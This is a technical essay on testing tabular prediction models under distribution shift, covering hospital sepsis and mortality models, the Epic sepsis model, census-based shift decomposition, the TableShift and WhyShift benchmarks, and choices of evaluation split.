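TableShift has four tasks built from hospital records, and none of them holds out a hospital for testing. Gardner and colleagues did try such a split for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their data come from a 2019 competition, which Reyna, Josef and colleagues (2020) describe in *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data*. Each row covers one hour of a patient's stay in intensive care, and the model predicts whether sepsis will begin within six hours. According to *Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI*, the public records cover 20,336 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and 20,000 at Emory University Hospital in Atlanta.

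Accuracy can hardly reveal a gap between these two hospitals, so the lack of one is weaker evidence than it sounds. Only about 1.8% of the rows are positive, so a rule that never predicts sepsis is right 98.2% of the time. If the share were 2.2% at one hospital and 1.4% at the other, the rule's accuracy would differ by 0.8 points, below the 1-point minimum that Gardner and colleagues set. A model could rank patients well in Boston and no better than chance in Atlanta without showing a gap in accuracy.

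They split the rows at 47 hours in intensive care instead. If that column counts the hours since admission, as their description suggests, a patient who stayed for 60 hours has 47 rows in the training set and 13 in the held-out set. Nearly all the "new" patients would then have earlier rows in the training set. The split tests whether a model built on the first two days of a stay still works on the third day, with the same staff, equipment and record-keeping. It doesn't test what a hospital in another city needs to know, which is how the model performs when all of those change.

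The 6-point gap is also weak evidence about the models, because the share of positive rows rises from 1.2% in the ID test to 7.5% in the OOD test. Eleven of the twelve methods have the same accuracies (98.8% and 92.5%) as a rule that never predicts sepsis.

The competition organisers kept a third hospital's records hidden. The teams trained on the two public hospitals, and their models generally did much worse at the third. Reyna and colleagues scored the models by ROC-AUC and by a utility score, which rewards early alarms and penalises missed cases and false alarms. The table shows how similar the models' rankings were at two hospitals, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

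| Score | Boston and Atlanta | Boston and hidden hospital | Atlanta and hidden hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Utility | 0.95 | −0.03 | 0.01 |

A hospital that chose the team with the best utility score on the public data would have done no better than choosing at random. The ranking by ROC-AUC did carry over, so the thresholds are the most likely cause, because utility depends on when a model raises an alarm and ROC-AUC does not. Reyna and colleagues add that models did particularly badly if they had encoded one hospital's data-collection practices.

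### Emergency admissions and Medicare patients

The readmission task uses 99,493 hospital stays of diabetic patients at 130 US facilities between 1999 and 2008. The records distinguish 21 admission sources, such as a physician's referral or a transfer from another hospital. The withheld source is the emergency room, selected in the sweep described earlier. Facilities that also admit patients from other sources have rows on both sides of the split, so it tests models on a new admission source at facilities already in the training data.

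By one measure, the models do no worse on emergency patients, whose admission route is new to them, than in the ID test. A rule that never predicts readmission is 58.4% accurate in the ID test and 50.6% accurate on emergency patients, while CatBoost scores 65.9% and 61.8%. CatBoost therefore makes 18% fewer errors than the rule in the ID test and 23% fewer on emergency patients.

The label may also differ from its description. Gardner and colleagues describe the outcome as readmission within 30 days, but about 46% of the rows are positive. In the source file, roughly 11% of stays led to a readmission within 30 days and another 35% led to a later one, so the label probably includes both.

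The two intensive-care tasks use 23,944 first stays at Beth Israel. In one, the model predicts from the first 24 hours whether the stay will exceed three days, and Medicare patients are withheld from training. In the other, it predicts death in hospital, and both Medicare and Medicaid patients are withheld. Medicare mainly covers people aged 65 and over, so both splits remove most older patients from the training data. An insurer that sells private policies might have data like this, but a hospital would not.

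When predicting death in hospital, LightGBM makes 36% fewer errors than the constant predictor on the ID test, but only 6% fewer on the withheld patients. That drop is too large to be row-level noise, even though the ID test has only 890 rows. CatBoost's drop, from 22% to 13%, could be noise. Age may explain some of the decline, since a tree has few examples for learning how risk changes among the very old.

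Beth Israel supplied all the data for these two tasks and about half the patients for the sepsis task. Its records, published as a series of databases called MIMIC, also dominate the wider literature. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (2025), a systematic review, found that only 84 of 572 studies tested their model on outside data, and 67 of those 84 used MIMIC for training or testing, so many external validations can still cover few hospitals.

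### Moving a model from one hospital to another

The eICU database allows a broader test because it covers 208 US hospitals in one telehealth programme. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, began with 70,126 stays at 179 of these hospitals. They selected the ten hospitals with the most stays, trained a logistic regression at each to predict death in hospital, and tested it at the others. Every model used the same 14 features and the same number of patients, 1,631.

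The median ROC-AUC at the test hospital was 0.801, and the middle half of the results lay between 0.778 and 0.832. The median shift gap was −0.018, with the middle half between −0.065 and 0.032, so the model appeared to perform better after more than a quarter of the transfers.

Much of that spread in the gaps is probably noise. Singh and colleagues set aside 10% of each hospital's patients for the ID score, or about 163 people, of whom perhaps ten died. An ROC-AUC based on ten deaths has a standard error of about 0.08, enough to produce the entire published spread even if every true gap were the same. The test scores are more reliable because each is based on roughly 100 deaths. Their standard deviation across hospitals is still about 0.03 after subtracting the noise, which suggests that performance does vary between hospitals.

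Singh and colleagues also measured the **calibration slope**, which is the coefficient from a logistic regression of the actual outcome on the log odds of the predicted risk. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. The median slope was 0.853. At that slope, if nothing else is wrong with the probabilities, a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to a true risk of about 87%, and a predicted 2% to about 3.5%. Errors of that size may be tolerable, but a quarter of the slopes were below 0.725.

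When they pooled the hospitals into four US regions and moved models between regions, the median gap shrank to −0.001 and the median slope rose to 0.968. The regional models trained on a wider variety of hospitals, but they also had 5,000 patients instead of 1,631, and each regional test averaged over many hospitals, which hides poor results at individual ones. The comparison cannot separate these three possible explanations for the improvement.

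Pooling did less to make the models perform equally well for different patients. The share of deaths that the models failed to flag differed between racial groups by a median of 9 percentage points across hospitals and 4 points across regions. The groups that fared worse varied between transfers, so a hospital cannot infer this difference from a good overall ROC-AUC.

In *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018) used the same database and found that a single model trained across many hospitals transferred well to new ones, even compared with a model retrained on the new hospital's own data. Cross-validation over many hospitals also gave a reasonable estimate of performance at new ones.

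### Internal-external validation

Clinical researchers call this design **internal-external validation**. With k hospitals, the tester trains a model on all but one, scores it on the one left out, and repeats this until each hospital has been left out once, which gives k scores. The tester then trains the final model on all k hospitals. TableShift's sweeps train and test in the same way but keep only the groups with the largest gap.

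Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, applied the design to 311,400 stays from four data sources, three of which are single hospitals and the fourth eICU. They trained neural networks to predict death in intensive care, acute kidney injury and sepsis. The table gives the ROC-AUC at each source for a model trained on the other three. The last two rows are calculated from these scores.

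| Withheld source | Death | Kidney injury | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUMCdb (Netherlands) | 0.819 | 0.856 | 0.742 |
| HiRID (Switzerland) | 0.791 | 0.683 | 0.746 |
| eICU (US) | 0.827 | 0.804 | 0.711 |
| MIMIC-IV (US) | 0.833 | 0.835 | 0.787 |
| Mean | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 95% range for a fifth source | 0.75 to 0.88 | 0.52 to 1.00 | 0.64 to 0.86 |

The means for death and kidney injury are only 0.03 apart, but the ranges tell a hospital very different things. A fifth hospital can expect a useful model of death. Its model of kidney injury might be excellent or barely better than chance. With s as the standard deviation of the k scores, the range is

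mean ± t · s · √(1 + 1/k)

where t is 3.18 for four sources. The 1 under the root represents the new hospital's own difference from the average, and testing more hospitals does not remove it. More hospitals do give a better estimate of s and bring t down towards 1.96. The formula assumes that the new hospital resembles a random draw from the same population, with normally distributed scores, and it ignores the overlap in training data between the four models. Four sources are too few to check any of this.

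A model can score low at a new hospital because the patients there are harder to predict, even if it transfers well. Rockenschaub and colleagues therefore also trained a model on each source's own data. At HiRID, the local model of kidney injury scored 0.826 and the outside model scored 0.683, so the loss of 0.14 is real. The comparison can also reveal a loss that doesn't show up in the shift gap. A sepsis model trained on eICU scored 0.749 there and 0.769 on MIMIC, which looks like a gain, but a model trained on MIMIC scored 0.824 on MIMIC.

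Models trained on a single source sometimes lost far more. The largest drop was for a Dutch model of kidney injury, whose ROC-AUC was 0.21 lower on eICU. Models trained on several sources did roughly as well as the best single-source model, which is useful because a hospital rarely knows in advance which single source will work best. However, their predicted probabilities were worse and often too high. Death rates ranged from 5.5% in eICU to 15.8% in AUMCdb, so a model that learned its average risk from another source could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

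Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that earlier studies struggled to find a gap between regions or hospitals within eICU because the collection has some 200 hospitals, so nearly every withheld hospital closely resembles one in training. The same explanation fits Johnson and colleagues' result. It also gives a reason to doubt that their result extends to hospitals outside the telehealth programme, which may not resemble any in training.

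*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) covers 400,000 patients in nine databases from three continents. The researchers treat three databases as especially unlike the rest: a children's hospital in China, a Chinese database limited to patients with a suspected infection, and a group of hospitals around Chicago with sparser records. They kept these out of training for most of their tests because someone building a model for an ordinary adult unit would do the same. Withholding the children's hospital changes the country, the record system and the kind of patient at once, so its score cannot show which change caused any drop in performance. Two of the other databases come from Beth Israel, one from before it changed its software in 2008 and one from after. Withholding only one of them tests the model on a new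 period and a new record system, but not on a new hospital.

According to their study, a hospital with very few local patients should use the outside model unchanged. A hospital with more should refit that model on local data, and one with enough should train its own model and ignore the outside data. The number of patients needed for each step depends on the hospital and the outcome.

### The Epic sepsis model

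Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was a logistic regression with the same coefficients at every hospital. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, 7% of them with sepsis. Its ROC-AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports that the model missed two-thirds of the sepsis patients and that Epic disputed the study.

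Results at other hospitals were very different. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) puts the ROC-AUC in outside tests of this first version between 0.47, slightly worse than chance, and 0.83. In Rockenschaub and colleagues' simulation, the scores for sepsis at withheld sources ranged only from 0.711 to 0.787. The two sets of results involve different models, patients and definitions of sepsis, so the contrast is only suggestive. Still, the spread of scores was about five times as wide in real deployments as in the simulation, and the lowest real score was well below the range calculated above for a fifth source.

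Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and each health system can adjust it to its own past patients. By August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations with 731 hospitals using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems after they switched to the second version. For each system, the researchers found the score, from 0 to 100, at which an alarm catches 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

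| Health system | ROC-AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients with sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one, which scored between 0.65 and 0.84, at all four systems. But each system had adjusted the new version to its own patients before using it, so the scores measure how well it works on new patients at familiar hospitals, and we can't infer from them how the unadjusted model would do at a new hospital. Epic had also changed the algorithm and the definition of sepsis, so it is hard to say how much local training contributed to the improvement.

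Even with local training, one threshold would not suit every system. Emory's threshold of 37 would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan, and Michigan's threshold of 14 would set off many more alarms at Emory. Staff would already have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who will develop sepsis within 12 hours.

### What pooled records leave out

The Epic model ran into several problems that a tester will rarely meet in a pooled research database, including a difference in coding. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, while the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of those researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. Part of the gap between Epic's figures and 0.63 therefore comes from the different definitions.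 *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) reports that Epic trained the second version on a clinical definition.

In a pooled database, one team writes the definitions and applies them to every hospital as consistently as the records allow, though some differences remain. Rockenschaub and colleagues lacked usable laboratory cultures for two of their sources, so there they inferred suspected infection from antibiotics alone. They also screened the features for systematic differences between sources and removed impossible values. A hospital that installs a model has to do this work itself. If it records creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in micromoles per litre and the model expects milligrams per decilitre, every value will be about 88 times too high. Researchers would catch that mistake while building the database, so testing on a withheld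 hospital would never reveal its effect.

The problem of **missing features** disappears in much the same way. Rockenschaub and colleagues chose their 52 features partly because the sources had them in common, and they left out all medication. They also dropped 80 eICU hospitals (38.5%) from the sepsis task because these had no recorded cases. Poor records plausibly explain this, and such a hospital may still buy a sepsis model. A tester can imitate part of the problem by blanking a column at the withheld hospital, such as a blood test that it might not run routinely. This shows how the model performs with a known gap, but the tester has to guess which gaps will occur.

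Differences in workflow affect when information arrives. Epic's second version gives unreliable scores in the first hour unless the laboratory has returned a complete blood count. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed Epic's advice to ignore those early scores, and so left out patients who developed sepsis before a usable score existed. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases there catches only 42% of all cases. Such a threshold catches 51% of all cases in Oregon, 54% at Emory and 48% at MetroHealth.

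Historical records preserve some of this, since they show which tests a hospital ordered and how often. They are less reliable about which data a model would have had at the time. A nurse may take a reading at ten o'clock and enter it at noon, timestamped ten. The database then gives the model the reading at ten, but a live system would not have had it until noon. Holding out the whole hospital does not help, because late entries in its records also carry the earlier time.

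Clinicians' reactions to the model are the hardest thing to simulate, because records from hospitals that never used it don't contain their effects. Suppose a model of death flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would die under ordinary care. Doctors treat them sooner and save 20. Only 20 of the 100 now die, so the model's usefulness has lowered its share of correct alarms from 40% to 20%. A sepsis model can instead look more accurate than it is. The clinical definition of sepsis requires an order for cultures and antibiotics, and an alarm may prompt a doctor to order both. If the patient's organs are failing for some other reason, the record will then show a case of sepsis that the model appears to have predicted.

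Old records do show some of the interaction between doctors and a model. The first version of Epic's model used antibiotics as a feature, so a high score could simply mean that a doctor already suspected an infection. A tester can check for this by counting only the scores from before the first relevant order. Wong, Currey and colleagues did this for the second version, and its ROC-AUC fell by at most 0.03.

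They also looked for signs that alarms were creating cases, and found that the recorded rate of sepsis had not changed after the switch. This is only partly reassuring, because all four systems had used the first version's alarms before, so the earlier rates would include any cases those alarms had created. Running both versions silently, with no alarms for staff to see, would have answered the question, but the four systems could not do this because they relied on the alarms to care for patients.

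## New states: finding out what changed between groups

The US Census Bureau runs the American Community Survey in every state with the same questions and answer codes. Training a model on one state and testing it on another therefore avoids many of the problems that incompatible records cause in hospital data. If the model does worse in the new state, the people there may differ in their features, such as age, or people with the same features may have different outcomes. A shift gap combines these two effects, although they need different fixes.

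### Splitting a gap into parts

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, separate the two effects by comparing the groups on the kinds of people that both contain. Write p(x) and q(x) for the distributions of features in the training group and the new group, and R_P(x) and R_Q(x) for the model's error rates on rows with features x in each group. The two error rates can be compared only where x occurs in both groups, so Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution

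s(x) ∝ p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

which is large where both groups have many rows and zero where either has none. The rise in the error rate then splits into three parts, where E_s means an average over s:

rise in error = (E_s[R_P] − E_p[R_P]) + (E_s[R_Q] − E_s[R_P]) + (E_q[R_Q] − E_s[R_Q])

In the middle part, only the relation between features and outcome changes. In the other two, only the features change, from the training group's mix to the shared mix in the first part and from the shared mix to the new group's mix in the third.

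Suppose a model predicts from job type alone whether a worker earns at least $50,000. It was trained in state A, which has no miners, and is now used in state B. It predicts "no" for service workers and "yes" for everyone else.

| Job | Share of workers in A | Share in B | Share in the shared distribution | Error rate in A | Error rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service | 75% | 25% | 60% | 10% | 20% |
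| Office | 25% | 25% | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| Mining | 0% | 50% | 0% | – | 30% |

The decomposition needs four averages:

- A's workers with A's error rates: 15%
- the shared mix with A's error rates: 18%
- the shared mix with B's error rates: 28%
- B's workers with B's error rates: 30%

The error rate rises by 15 points. Differences in the features account for 5 of these points (3 + 2), and a different relation between the features and the outcome accounts for the other 10.

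Real tables have too many combinations of features to tally this way, so Cai and colleagues train a second model, a classifier that estimates the probability π(x) that a row comes from the new group. If the groups have equal numbers of rows, they weight each training row by π(x) and each new row by 1 − π(x), then compute the weighted error rates. In the example, π is 25% for a service worker and 50% for an office worker. Weighting A's workers this way gives a ratio of service to office workers of 0.75 × 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.5, or 60 to 40, as in the table.

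The split between the two feature parts is somewhat arbitrary. If s(x) were proportional to the smaller of p(x) and q(x), the shared mix would be half service and half office workers, and the feature parts would be 5 and 0 instead of 3 and 2, while the relation part would still be 10. In a supplement to the journal version, Cai and colleagues found that their results were generally not very sensitive to the choice of s(x).

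The method fails if the groups' feature values don't overlap, as with home equity borrowers split at a risk estimate of 63. When the overlap is small, a few rows carry nearly all the weight and the estimates are noisy. A column that names the state has to be left out, since the classifier could use it to tell where every row came from. The method also works only for scores that average over single rows, such as accuracy, so it can't be used for the F1 score or ROC-AUC.

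### Three shifts with known causes

Cai and colleagues tried the method on 2018 census data, predicting whether a person has a job. They created each shift themselves, so they knew the correct answer. The table breaks down each accuracy loss in percentage points and lists the repair they tried.

| Training group and new group | Features: training to shared | Relation | Features: shared to new | Repair | Accuracy in the new group |
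|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, then Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 | Add education as a feature | 61% to 70% |
| Only people up to 25, then everyone | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 | Train on more people of all ages | 66% to 73% |
| Too many people up to 25, then everyone | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | Reweight the training rows | 69% to 80% |

For Maryland, the researchers had deliberately removed education from the features. People in Maryland tend to be more educated than people in West Virginia, and education affects employment. The standard error of the relation part is about 1 point, so the 6.3 points are unlikely to be due to chance.

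This case also shows that p(y|x) can differ between states because the table lacks a column. Suppose that in both states 80% of people with a degree have a job, as do 60% of those without one. If 20% of people have a degree in one state and 50% in the other, the employment rates are 64% and 70%. Without an education column, people with the same recorded features would have different chances of a job in the two states, which is concept shift. Adding the column makes the same difference covariate shift.

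The age experiments were meant to distinguish a mild shift in features from a severe one. A model needs new rows if its training data include nobody over 25, but if older people are only too rare, the existing rows for them can be given more weight. In the third experiment, the last part was still the largest, which Cai and colleagues' guide treats as a reason to suggest collecting new data, yet reweighting worked. A tester should therefore check directly whether the training data contain any of the people in question.

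The feature part can be large simply because the new group has more people who are hard to predict. For example, few people under 18 have jobs, whereas those between 18 and 25 may be studying, working or both, so any model will make more errors on the older group. The supplement therefore also describes a decomposition of **regret**, which is the model's error minus the error of the best model for that group. A locally trained model can stand in for the best one, as in the hospital studies. If regret is low despite a large loss of accuracy, retraining will not help much, though more informative features might.

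*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to individual features and gives confidence intervals for every part of the decomposition. The method divides the features into baseline ones, such as demographics, and others, such as diagnoses. It then splits the performance loss into three parts, due to changes in: the baseline features, the other features among people with the same baseline, and the outcome among people with the same values for all features. For the last two parts, it scores each feature by how well a shift in that feature alone would reproduce the pattern of losses across different kinds of people.

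Their intervals matter because a tester often has few labelled rows from the new group. But their formula averages over everyone in that group, so every kind of person in it must also appear in the training data. The formula would not work with the miners in the example above, whereas the shared distribution excludes them.

### How often the relation changes

Liu and colleagues applied Cai and colleagues' method widely in WhyShift, a benchmark with five datasets. Three come from the American Community Survey and cover income, moving house and public health insurance. The other two cover the severity of US traffic accidents and whether a taxi ride lasts more than 30 minutes. Liu and colleagues trained 22 methods with up to 200 settings each, for a total of more than 86,000 configurations. The table gives the accuracy loss of a tuned XGBoost model in seven selected cases.

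| Outcome | Trained on | Tested on | Loss in points | Share due to the relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City | Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income of $50,000 or more | California | Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moved house | Mississippi | Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska | Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe accident | California | Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
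| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 | New York, 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income of $50,000 or more | Mostly younger Californians | Mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

The last case is artificial. Liu and colleagues made it by resampling Californians by age because they had found so few natural shifts caused mainly by features. Among pairs with a loss of more than 8 points, they report that the relation caused over half the loss in 87.2% of pairs and over 60% of it in 70.2%. (Their introduction puts the share of pairs "primarily" due to the relation at 80%.)

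They describe these as percentages of 169 pairs, but that can't be right, because no whole number of pairs out of 169 comes to 87.2%. The six natural cases have 169 possible pairs of training and test groups before those with small losses are removed. The smallest total that fits both percentages is 47, with 41 and 33 pairs, so the finding may rest on a few dozen large losses. Of the 169 possible pairs, 163 use one of three training states (California, Mississippi and Nebraska), so something unusual about one of these states could affect many results.

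The general pattern is still plausible. Liu and colleagues suggest that tables often lack features that matter, such as local economic conditions, while a photograph usually contains what a person needs to label it. They also examined five tables that researchers often use to compare demographic groups. For each, they trained a model on the largest group by race and sex, tested it on the smallest, and computed

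relative regret = (error of the transferred model ÷ lowest error possible in the new group) − 1

If the transferred model is wrong on 24% of rows and the best local model on 16%, relative regret is 50%. Relative regret was small in all five tables, so a benchmark made only from such groups would make it seem that the relation seldom changes.

### Where the relation changed: California and Puerto Rico

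Knowing that the relation changed doesn't tell a tester which people it changed for. Liu and colleagues investigated this for the income model, using 20,000 rows from California and 4,000 from Puerto Rico. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a classifier to tell the two places apart, and use it to weight both sets of rows towards the shared distribution.
2. Train one income model on the weighted Californian rows and another on the weighted Puerto Rican rows.
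3. For each person, take the difference between the two models' predictions.
4. Train a shallow decision tree to predict the size of this difference from the person's features.

Each branch of the tree defines a group by a few rules that a person can read. With XGBoost, the two models disagreed most about college-educated women aged 31 or over who worked about 35 to 49 hours a week in fields such as management, finance, law and education. With a neural network, the group was similar but did not depend on occupation.

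Many of these jobs depend on communication, so Liu and colleagues guessed that language might matter. They added a column from the survey for how well each person speaks English, and the accuracy loss fell from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same column made no significant difference for a model moved from California to South Dakota.

The improvement may have another explanation. Wages are much lower in Puerto Rico, even for people who speak English well. A model trained in California can learn that people with poor English seldom earn $50,000, and would then predict lower incomes for many Puerto Ricans. Those predictions would often be right even if English had little effect on pay there. In that case the English column would partly identify Puerto Rico, and it might mislead the model in a place where few people speak English but wages are high. Testing the model separately on Puerto Ricans who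 speak English well would help distinguish the two explanations.

### How much of TableShift's pattern is arithmetic

Across 15 tasks, Gardner and colleagues reached a different conclusion. They measured label, covariate and concept shift, but only label shift, measured as the square of the change in the base rate, clearly correlated with the size of the gap, at about 0.7.

Some of this correlation must be arithmetic, since a constant predictor's accuracy changes by exactly as much as the base rate. In four tasks, most methods have the same two accuracies as a constant predictor, to three digits:

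| Task | Constant predictor, ID | Constant predictor, OOD | Methods with the same two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood Lead | 97.1% | 92.0% | 12 of 12 |
| Sepsis | 98.8% | 92.5% | 11 of 12 |
| ICU Mortality | 91.5% | 87.6% | 11 of 17 |
| HELOC | 74.5% | 43.1% | 8 of 12 |

In total, 42 of 53 results have gaps equal to the change in the base rate, whatever else differs between the groups. Three more methods come within 0.3 points of the constant predictor on ICU Mortality. Outside these four tasks, all 19 methods on Diabetes score within a point of the constant predictor on both tests, as do 11 of 17 on ICU Length of Stay.

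If every method in the benchmark had been a constant predictor, the correlation between the gap and the squared change in the base rate would have been 0.97. The observed correlation of 0.7 is therefore not evidence that label shift has a further effect on models. It is lower than 0.97 because some models learned enough to depart from the constant predictor.

The correlation between the published gaps for the tuned trees and the plain change in the base rate is 0.73 over all fifteen tasks. Leaving out the four tasks in the table only lowers it to 0.67. Leaving out instead the four tasks with the largest changes in the base rate (Public Health Insurance, HELOC, ASSISTments and College Scorecard) lowers it to 0.19.

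Three of these four datasets are poor evidence about label shift. Most HELOC models rejected every applicant, strict label shift explains at most 5 of the 36 points CatBoost lost on ASSISTments, and the change in College Scorecard's base rate may come from missing completion rates. Only Public Health Insurance has no obvious defect of this kind. Its base rate changed by 41 points, and the tuned trees lost 14 points.

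ID accuracy and label shift probably explain less of the variation in OOD accuracy than the 99% that Gardner and colleagues' linear regression gave. The same regression on the published XGBoost scores for the fifteen tasks gives an R² of 0.77, measured as the improvement over always guessing the average OOD accuracy. R² rises to 0.99 if the regression has no constant term, because statistical software then usually measures the improvement over always guessing zero. On that scale, guessing 76% for every task gives an R² of 0.96. The two factors help to predict OOD accuracy, but they leave about a quarter of XGBoost's variation between tasks unexplained.

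### Why the other two measures showed nothing

The lack of a correlation with covariate or concept shift is weak evidence, because Gardner and colleagues had no good way to measure either. Their covariate measure, a distance between the features of the two test sets, ranges from 1.3 for Childhood Lead to 64 billion for ICU Mortality. That range surely reflects the number and scale of the columns more than how different the patients are.

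Their measure of concept shift has a worse problem, since it doesn't use the outcomes in the new group. They trained a neural network on the training group, ran both test sets through it, and compared its internal activations. The activations depend only on the features, so the comparison is a second measure of covariate shift. In the tutoring example of concept shift, the measure would be close to zero even though accuracy fell by 30 points.

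The two measures have a correlation of 0.99, mainly because both are far larger for the two intensive-care tasks than for the rest. Gardner and colleagues took this as a hint that covariate shift, rather than concept shift, causes the part of the gap that the base rate doesn't explain. They called the finding exploratory and their measures approximate, but a measure that ignores outcomes cannot support even a tentative conclusion about concept shift.

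### Two names for the same gap

WhyShift and TableShift disagree less than they seem to, because label shift and a changed relation between features and label can describe the same change. Suppose the features have the same distribution in two states, but 20% of people in the old state have public health insurance, whatever their age or income, and 35% do in the new one. The accuracy of a model that always predicts "not covered" falls from 80% to 65%. Cai and colleagues' method attributes all 15 points to the changed relation, since people with the same features now have a different chance of coverage.

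Cai and colleagues note that their method can also compare the groups on a shared distribution of outcomes instead of features, which separates the effect of the base rate from the effect of changes within each outcome. In both states, the constant predictor is always wrong about covered people and always right about the others, so this version attributes all 15 points to the base rate. The feature-based and outcome-based answers are both correct, so WhyShift could find mostly changed relations in the same gaps where TableShift finds mostly changed base rates.

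The benchmarks also differ in their training data. A WhyShift model usually learns from one state, while a TableShift model for a regional task learns from every region but one. In TableShift's income task, which uses the same survey with a threshold of $56,000, the tuned trees lost only 1.25 points in New England. Training on many states probably teaches a model a relation closer to the national average, and New England is also less unusual than Puerto Rico. Someone with a national dataset can't use WhyShift's percentages, which cover only losses above 8 points, to estimate how often the relation will change.

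The evidence favours Liu and colleagues on the narrower question of large losses between single states, because they measured what happened to people with similar features and TableShift has no measure that could contradict them. Their finding holds only for the features in these tables, however. Adding a useful column could turn part of a changed relation between features and outcome into a change in features, as adding education did in Maryland.

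### Choosing a repair

**A new threshold** is the easiest repair because it needs no retraining. The outcome-based version of the decomposition shows when it is likely to work. The tester compares the shares of positive and negative rows that the model gets right in each group. If both shares are about the same in the old and new states, the result is consistent with strict label shift, and correcting the odds for the new base rate should be enough. A new threshold will help little if the model gives everyone nearly the same probability, as some of the HELOC models may have done.

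**Reweighting** suits a drop in performance that comes mostly from a change in features, provided that the training data include some of the people who are more common in the new state. It needs the new state's features but not its outcomes, so an agency could adapt an employment model using a survey that never asked about employment. If the training data include no such people, someone has to collect data from them. Feng and colleagues warn that a diagnosis may be more common among a hospital's new patients because they are sicker or because staff record it differently. Retraining may help in the first case, but in the second the hospital may do better to change how staff record diagnoses.

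When the relation has changed, more data from the old state only helps the model learn the old relation more precisely. A new feature can fix this if it captures what differs between the states, and training with it may not require outcomes from the new state. But it is hard to know which feature to add. The search for affected groups gave Liu and colleagues a useful clue in Puerto Rico, but their failure in South Dakota shows that each new state may need a different feature.

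**Local data** with known outcomes are the most dependable remedy for a changed relation, and the most expensive. Liu and colleagues compared adding 250 random rows from Puerto Rico to the training data with adding 250 from the group where the two income models disagreed most. The targeted rows were more effective across five standard methods. This is a promising way to spend a small survey budget, but finding the group took 4,000 Puerto Rican rows with known incomes, and anyone who already has those could train on them instead. Targeting would save money if the group found in one new state were also the right one to survey in the next. Liu and colleagues warn that intensive data collection from a marginalized group may raise privacy concerns.

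Two newer methods try to make better use of local information. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) uses a language model to turn each row into numbers and adds a description of the state, which can include labelled examples from it. The researchers adapt the model by replacing the old state's description with the new one's. They study all 2,550 ordered pairs of states in the income data, so, unlike WhyShift, their work does not depend on a few training states. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, first test whether any subgroup has an unacceptably large loss, then look for the features that explain it. The model can then be repaired for the people who need it without changing predictions for those it already serves well.

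All of these diagnoses need some labelled rows from the new state, even when the repair does not. With 1,000 such rows and an accuracy near 61%, the standard error of the accuracy is 1.5 points. Estimates of the parts of the gap are usually less certain because the weighting discards some information. An agency with only 100 rows could detect a loss like Puerto Rico's, but it could seldom tell whether a change in the features or in their relation to the label had caused it.

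## Group splits compared with random and time-based splits

A random split tests a model on groups and years that also appear in the training data, while a group split tests it on groups left out of training. A time-based split trains the model on earlier rows and tests it on later ones, usually from the same groups, to estimate how well it will predict future rows. Results on the same dataset can differ across the three splits.

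Suppose a company has exam scores from 40 schools over five years and wants to predict each student's score. Schools differ with a standard deviation of 6 points. Exams are harder in some years than in others, with a standard deviation of 4, and a school's results in a single year stray from its usual level with a standard deviation of 3. Students in the same school and year differ by 10. The model learns the averages for the schools and years in its training data, and falls back on the overall average for anything new. If the four kinds of variation are independent, their variances add. Ignoring small errors in the averages, the typical (root-mean-square) error is then:

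| Split | What the model doesn't know | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Random | The student | √100 = 10.0 points |
| Temporal | The student, the year, the school's change that year | √(100 + 16 + 9) = 11.2 points |
| Group | The student, the school, its change that year | √(100 + 36 + 9) = 12.0 points |
| Group and temporal | All four | √(100 + 36 + 16 + 9) = 12.7 points |

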